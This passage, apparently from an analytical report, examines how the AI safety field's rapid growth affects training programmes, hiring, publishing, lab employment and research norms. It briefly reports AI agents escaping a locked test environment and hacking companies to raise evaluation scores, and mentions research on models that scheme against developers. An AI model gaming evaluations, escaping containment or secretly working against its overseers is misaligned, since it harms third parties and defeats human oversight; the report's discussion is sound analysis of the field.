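A lottery among the best applicants would give stronger evidence. Kidd opposes one because MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and because results would take 6 to 18 months. Looking up what happened to past applicants would avoid both problems. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results. Publishing them would help other donors, although a funder's review of its own grantee can't replace an independent study.

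### What employers can't find

Employers told MATS in late-2025 interviews that they were most short of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. A bad hire would do too much harm to these organisations, so they rely on recommendations from researchers they trust.

Research managers are also scarce, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves. In 2024 MATS had interviewed 31 people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* and sorted staff into three types:

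- Connectors start new lines of research.
- Iterators run experiments on existing ones.
- Amplifiers manage people, communicate and help a team grow.

Most employers wanted iterators, but organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Kidd has since told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting amplifiers is the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

Operations staff handle work such as contracts, payroll and hiring. An organisation can often recruit a lawyer or an accountant from outside the field, but programme managers usually need to know the field well. The hardest posts to fill are senior ones, such as head of operations or chief of staff. Candidates tend to be either experienced people who know little about AI safety or committed people with little experience. Leaving such a post empty can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else. Foundations have similar trouble finding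 grantmakers.

In policy, employers want people who understand both the technology and government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how regulations get written, and they can't learn much of this from books. Some government jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. MATS interviewed fewer people in policy, so the evidence here is more limited.

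These shortages exist despite large numbers of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Yet some positions stay empty for months. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

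Employers may be causing part of the shortage. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and three said they found it hard to judge experience from outside the field. A reader with 20 years in public health said several people had told her government employees were too rigid for this work. But one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people frustrated with the process may be overrepresented.

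### Why selecting for research talent leaves other gaps

The shortages result partly from what fellowships look for. MATS's scoring, for example, gives research skills far more weight than soft skills. An excellent organiser with average research skills would struggle to get in, and there are few comparable programmes for managers or operations staff. Fellowships also help newcomers meet employers and earn references from people in the field, both of which are hard to do without one.

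Student groups could supply some of these people, since their organisers already recruit, plan events and manage volunteers. But most organisers want to be researchers, partly because they study computer science and technical jobs tend to pay better. The field also often promotes researchers to run organisations, which takes them away from research, and they may not be good managers.

Training more junior researchers doesn't quickly produce senior ones. If a senior researcher can supervise four people well, an organisation with five senior researchers can take on 20 juniors, whether 50 or 500 apply. The rest don't get the experience that would make them senior. The fellowships also rely on many of the same people as mentors, so supervising fellows may leave them less time for junior colleagues.

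### What AI may change

AI systems can already do some of the work that organisations used to give junior researchers, such as writing code for an experiment. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for such work within two to five years. They said senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone then has to rewrite it.

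Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. This would be a big change from 2024, when most employers wanted iterators. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts deserve some caution. AI could also ease the shortage of supervisors by answering the routine questions that juniors now bring to them.

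If employers stop hiring juniors, they will eventually run out of people to promote. How much this matters depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. If it is ten years away, training juniors now is the only way to have enough senior researchers later. But few of today's students will become senior within three years, so if it arrives that soon, helping experienced people from other fields move into AI safety would do more good.

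### Should the programmes keep growing?

The best argument for expanding the programmes is that their selection is so unreliable that they must be rejecting some excellent people. A few exceptional alumni could justify the money spent on everyone else, particularly if they start organisations that hire others. MATS says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded one. Employers also benefit even when a programme doesn't change anyone's career, because they learn far more from watching someone do research for three months than from an interview. And if philanthropic funding rises as fast as donors expect, organisations will need many more people to hire.

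The argument against training more people is that the field may not have room for those it is already training. Three of the 18 extension fellows who replied in late 2024 were unemployed, and the number of fellows has since grown much faster than the number of people able to supervise them. At least three of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had left stable, well-paid jobs to enter the field while supporting families. Encouraging more people to take that risk would be hard to justify if most of them will never find a post.

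Funding more places for junior researchers would therefore be a poor use of money unless the number of mentors and jobs grows too. There is a much stronger case for funding programmes that train research managers, operations staff and policy specialists, or that help senior people change fields. The fellowships would be among the first to benefit. MATS said in *Recruiting Lead*, a job advertisement from August 2026, that it wants to double its team and fill more than 40 roles a year, and it will be competing with other organisations for many of the same people.

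## How has growth changed the community's norms?

In the mid-2010s, researchers at the dedicated AI safety institutes shared much of their work on forums and in private documents. Much of it was theory about agents nobody had built, and many of the researchers came from effective altruism or the rationalist community. Since then, experiments on language models have largely replaced this theoretical work, safety papers have become common at machine-learning conferences, and many student organisers distance themselves from effective altruism. People in the field still disagree about whether to work at frontier labs, which now employ many more of them. Growth explains part of these changes, but better language models, commercial pressure on the labs and the collapse of FTX explain at least as much.

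### From forum posts to conference papers

As late as 2021, AI safety had no conference of its own, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), though three large AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, regularly held workshops on it. Many researchers instead posted their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and relied on comments from people they respected.

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing at the usual venues. They said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes his list and adds that publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like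 three years elsewhere. People who expect human-level AI within a few years are especially reluctant to wait.

Growth weakens Krueger's first reason. A researcher can know nearly everyone worth talking to in a field of 50 people, but has to write for strangers in a field of more than 1,000. Still, most of the shift towards conferences probably came from newcomers bringing their own habits. Most recent safety papers have no visible tie to a safety organisation, and their authors include many academics who would have submitted to a conference whatever their subject.

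Conference review gives safety researchers an audience outside their own circle. Krueger wrote that some claims popular on LessWrong, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents", lead established academics to dismiss the site's users as overconfident beginners. Reviewers who don't share those assumptions are more likely to question them. But reviewing in computer science is unpaid and often rushed, and some reviewers leave it to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers in general also now read most important papers as preprints, before any conference accepts them, so the safety community and the wider field have moved towards each other.

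Publishing has become harder at the labs, but not because the community has grown. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they thought would never get approval. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but if they are right, the labs' published research will make AI look safer than their own researchers think it is.

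### From theory to experiments on language models

By 2025, only about 3% of the technical staff in McAleese's count worked on agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical study of idealised agents. The move away from theory began before the field grew quickly. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed problems that researchers could study with existing systems, and later they had language models that could write, plan and sometimes deceive. The field would probably have moved towards experiments even if it had not grown.

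Growth may have pushed the field further in this direction. A common complaint is that newcomers choose tractable problems over central ones. Suppose a fellow has three months to produce something that will help them get a job. An experiment on a small model can give a clear result in a few weeks, while work on how to control a system much more capable than its overseers may give none. The fellow sensibly chooses the experiment, then a few years later mentors others in the same area. The field can fill up with similar experiments this way even if nobody thinks they matter more.

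Interpretability, the largest subfield at the main conferences, is often cited as an example of how growth has changed the community's norms. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, pointed to practical incentives in 2024, writing that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Other researchers in their field have complained that the newcomers rarely take part in mainstream academic venues and keep rediscovering existing methods.

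These criticisms suggest that funding and mentors influence newcomers' choice of problems more than a preference for easy ones does. If so, grantmakers could change what people work on without shrinking the field. Popular research topics can also lose favor. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

The best reply to the complaint is that some problems once considered central have become possible to study. The idea that a model might learn a goal its developers never intended was theoretical in 2019, but within a few years researchers had produced examples in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on an evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,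 2026). Researchers can study why the agents did this, and the question is close to what the early theorists worried about. It is also easier to show that a researcher is wrong when the claim rests on an experiment than when it rests on an argument about a hypothetical agent.

Researchers who run experiments can still be misled by their hopes or fears. The publication Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with research on ape language from 50 years ago. The paper warns that a close-knit group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. It takes the risk seriously and calls for better evidence.

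*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research needs a stricter standard of evidence than most machine learning. A typical machine learning paper shows that a system can do something and reports its average performance. A safety researcher often needs to show that a system will not do something, even when a user or the system itself is trying to get around the test. If a model behaves well 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% may be the only part that matters. On this view, moving to conferences could lead safety researchers to adopt a standard designed for a different purpose.

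Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices, including these:

| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risks | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets his standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

He concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The evidence is thin, partly because he did all the coding himself and the data are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. His test is also likely to miss replications, since other researchers usually replicate a paper after it comes out, too late for the paper to cite them. He is planning a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. That study would be much more informative if it also checked whether anyone later replicated each result.

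### Should safety researchers work at frontier labs?

Safety researchers have worked at AI companies since the early 2010s, when DeepMind could offer more resources and research time than a university. The labs have since become large businesses under much stronger pressure to release products. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the company's commercial work, but that this would probably be different now.

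The main argument for working at a lab is that a researcher there may be able to study a model before its release, with far more computing power than a university could provide. Krueger says many researchers think they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models, although some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. Supporters also argue that the labs will build these systems anyway, so it is better to have people inside who will notice dangers and can influence decisions.

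Opponents reply that safety staff can make the danger worse. Their research may make models easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and their presence can reassure the public that a company has the risks under control. Transformer calls this safety-washing, and describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present their own lab as the responsible one that must build the technology first. Some people who train for safety jobs also end up in other roles at the labs, and employees may stay quiet about problems to keep their jobs.

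In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and they asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

The safety community is itself divided. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from March 2023 to February 2024, in which experts described, among other things, mistakes the community had made. A reader of the LessWrong version, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, noticed a group of critics who wanted the field to be more independent, less connected to the leading AI companies and more focused on policy. The reader suspected that some of the people complaining about mistakes were complaining about each other.

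#### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not call for an immediate slowdown.

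The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

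The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company from launch day:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares may be too low, because the LinkedIn totals probably include people who work elsewhere in Google or don't work at the labs at all. In March, Glass.ai found only about 11,000 employees at four labs, including all three of these. Using that figure would put the combined share at about 10%.

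Many signatories must have worked outside the safety teams. These three labs had 1,095 signatories, while Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at all four labs. Even if the true number were twice that and every safety employee signed, about a third of the signatories would have worked on other teams. One OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish large improvements in training were easier to find, and now partly wished they were harder to find.

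The letter somewhat supports the argument for working inside the labs. Only people building these systems could have made this particular statement, and outsiders would have struggled to get Amodei and Pachocki to sign a petition. But it doesn't show that employees can persuade a company to make sacrifices, because the signatories asked the government to act and each lab is still free to carry on. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the admission that society might need more time, but thought the letter played down the danger and made AI's benefits sound like the natural outcome. The blogger thezvi thought the vagueness was worth it, since a stronger letter would have had fewer signatures.

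In the public list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the launch-day signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, while others may have worried about how colleagues or managers would react, despite their leaders' support.

Growth made a letter of this size possible, since few lab employees worked on or worried about these questions in 2016. Growth explains the letter's timing less well. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape a week earlier, and Anthropic had published research in June on AI systems improving themselves. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a slower race but a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. Employees who see it this way can support a coordinated slowdown while continuing to build the systems it would affect.

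### How close is the field to effective altruism?

The effective altruism movement supplied much of the field's early money and career advice, and people could easily treat the two communities as one. That became harder after student groups began to separate from the movement in 2022.

The AI safety community had begun to separate from effective altruism before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Harvard's AI safety group split off that spring, partly to recruit people who had other motives for working on AI safety. The collapse then gave people another strong reason to avoid the effective altruism label.

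Many newcomers also had no link to effective altruism. A robustness researcher, for example, could start testing chatbots for dangerous behaviour without ever having joined the movement. Even among people close to the movement, attachment varied. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the safety community, recalls meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said that they disagreed with some of its ideas but liked the community.

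The separation has changed what people call themselves more than who funds them. Most philanthropic money for AI safety still comes from funders with roots in effective altruism, particularly Coefficient Giving. Transformer argues that this creates a bubble in which funders, researchers and lab staff share offices and friends and may mistake agreement for truth. One example it gives is METR, which tests the labs' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so in this case at least, a grantee was willing to criticise its funder's circle.

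*Studying People to Study AI* cites scholars who say the field's links to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made its members too alike and excluded other voices. In the paper's account, the field responded to such criticism by expanding into areas such as technical AI governance, which develops tools for enforcing AI rules. Criticism may have contributed, but governments were also hiring people to test models, which is a simpler explanation for the interest in technical governance.

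Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety for years before becoming a critic, argues with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that the movement to prevent AI catastrophe and the leading labs share the same ideological roots. Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies, almost nobody would be talking about artificial general intelligence. The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports a strong connection between the movement and the labs. Torres's larger claim is hard to test, because companies also had plenty of commercial reasons to build more capable language models.

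### How courses, forums and prizes shape belief

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is the best-known study of the community by outsiders. Ahmed and four colleagues published it in April 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. To learn how the community develops and maintains itself, they examined four kinds of activity: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

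Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe a hypothetical student who follows the forums, takes a job building language models in order to reduce risks from AI, and keeps reading safety papers posted on the same forums. On this account, the student's first arguments, career plan and later evidence all come from the community, so the student has few chances to hear from anyone who rejects its basic assumptions. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take those assumptions with them.

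Ahmed told Hendrix that the team began the study in 2022, when FTX was giving the field a lot of money. She had noticed that some computer science professors accepted grants to take a term off teaching without asking what the funder wanted to achieve. She worried that money could spread the community's ideas to people who had never examined them. But a professor who treats the money as an ordinary grant may do the research without adopting the community's beliefs.

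The study is more convincing about how people encounter ideas than about what they end up believing, because researchers disagreed more than members of a closed circle should. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. AE Studio's 2024 survey similarly found that alignment researchers overestimated how many colleagues expected AGI within five years. Both results suggest that people in the field overestimate how much their colleagues agree, which supports the study's concern about social pressure but not the idea that everyone comes to agree.

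Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue on power and AI whose editors had a clear point of view. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published, in some cases because reviewers thought they were too negative or generalised too much about people. They had contributors review one another's work and wanted the reviews to be supportive. Sympathetic review can help unusual research get published, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that all the contributors share. Critics of the safety community say its forums have the same weakness.

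The community seems to have made little direct reply to the paper. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, none of the three comments discussed whether the argument was right. One reader couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and another comment suggested formatting changes. Critics of the field have paid more attention to the study, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on it to describe the ideas behind much current research and policymaking.

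### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (December 2025), measures the divide by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using lists of safety and ethics keywords and then a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

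Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. To get a network dense enough to analyse, they kept only authors with at least two papers, which left 4,564. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

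Each link in the network joins two people who have written a paper together. The main measure of separation is homophily, the share of links that join people from the same field:

Homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links

Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. The published figures for each field imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 links would have been within one field.

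Roytburg and Miller's result makes the divide look very large, but part of its apparent size comes from how they classified authors. A joint paper affects both co-authors' scores, so co-authors automatically tend to get similar labels. Two people who have written only two papers, both together, will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with randomly shuffled labels, but this doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling removes the automatic similarity. A better test would label each co-author using only the papers they wrote without the other.

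Roytburg and Miller also say that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right if 17% of links cross between the fields, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. The crossing links must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation must have assigned to either safety or ethics. Half the people in the network had some overlap with both fields, although a few stray keywords could be enough to make someone mixed.

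The study's other measures show a smaller divide. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist however the authors were divided between the fields.

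The separation between ethics and safety researchers is probably real but smaller than 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller trace it to two arguments. Ethics researchers often say that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Safety researchers can reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes an engineer could make to a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social researchers to work together.

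The study gives one figure for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether growth has widened the gap. Rapid growth could widen it by giving safety researchers more potential co-authors who share their interests, or narrow it by bringing in academics who already know people in ethics.

### Does fast growth dilute standards?

The most general worry about growth is that it lowers the quality of a community's thinking. The argument has four steps:

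- Newcomers arrive faster than experienced people can teach them.
- Many of them accept the field's conclusions without understanding the arguments.
- People who don't understand the arguments do worse research or choose the wrong problems.
- As newcomers become a larger share of the community, its standards move towards theirs.

There is good evidence that newcomers arrive faster than people can teach them. At McAleese's overall growth rate of 40% a year, about half the workforce would have joined within the past two years even if nobody left. Employers say they are short of people who can supervise juniors, and LessWrong tightened its moderation partly because of a surge of new users. Recruiting also occupies some of the people who could teach. *Now what?* warns that if everyone tried to double their impact by bringing in two more people, nobody would be left to do the research.

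The evidence about what newcomers understand is mostly anecdotal. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who are confused by the arguments for AI risk but accept the conclusions anyway. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, another post there, argues that guiding people into important careers before they can reason about the choice themselves may help in the short run but harm the movement later. A conversation with the founder of an AI safety careers service prompted that post. Neither post compares recent recruits with those of ten years ago, some of whom presumably also found *Superintelligence* persuasive without fully understanding its arguments.

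It is even less clear that people need to understand the whole argument to do good research. According to the outreach post, a flawed picture of the risk can lead to useless solutions, but someone might still do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. Each point seems true of different jobs. An engineer can make a monitoring system more reliable without an opinion on extinction, but someone choosing what a whole organisation should monitor needs a much better idea of what could go wrong.

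The claim that standards have fallen has the least support. Navaie's ten papers show weaknesses in some recent research, but he did not apply the same test to older work. The forum posts of the mid-2010s also had no formal review, and few contained experiments anyone could have replicated. If the field now publishes ten times as much, it will produce many more weak papers even if the proportion hasn't changed.

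The best reply to the argument is that newcomers bring their own standards. A statistician who joins the field may know less about instrumental convergence than a long-time LessWrong reader, but much more about how to tell whether an experiment's results are due to chance. When language researchers complain about interpretability trainees, they say that the safety community ignores earlier work, which is a fault in how the community trains people. In a small group that worries about groupthink, newcomers who don't share its assumptions could raise standards as easily as lower them.

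This reply applies best to people with experience in another field. It applies less well to a second-year student who learns everything about AI safety from one course and has no other standard to judge it by. The effect of growth on norms therefore depends partly on who joins, and the training programmes mostly select people early in their careers.

Someone could test the argument directly by asking experts from inside and outside the community to rate random samples of safety research, including forum posts, from 2016, 2021 and 2026. Removing names and dates would help, though raters could often guess the period from the models involved. The raters should also compare the best work from each year separately, because a large number of mediocre papers would lower the average without making the best ones worse.
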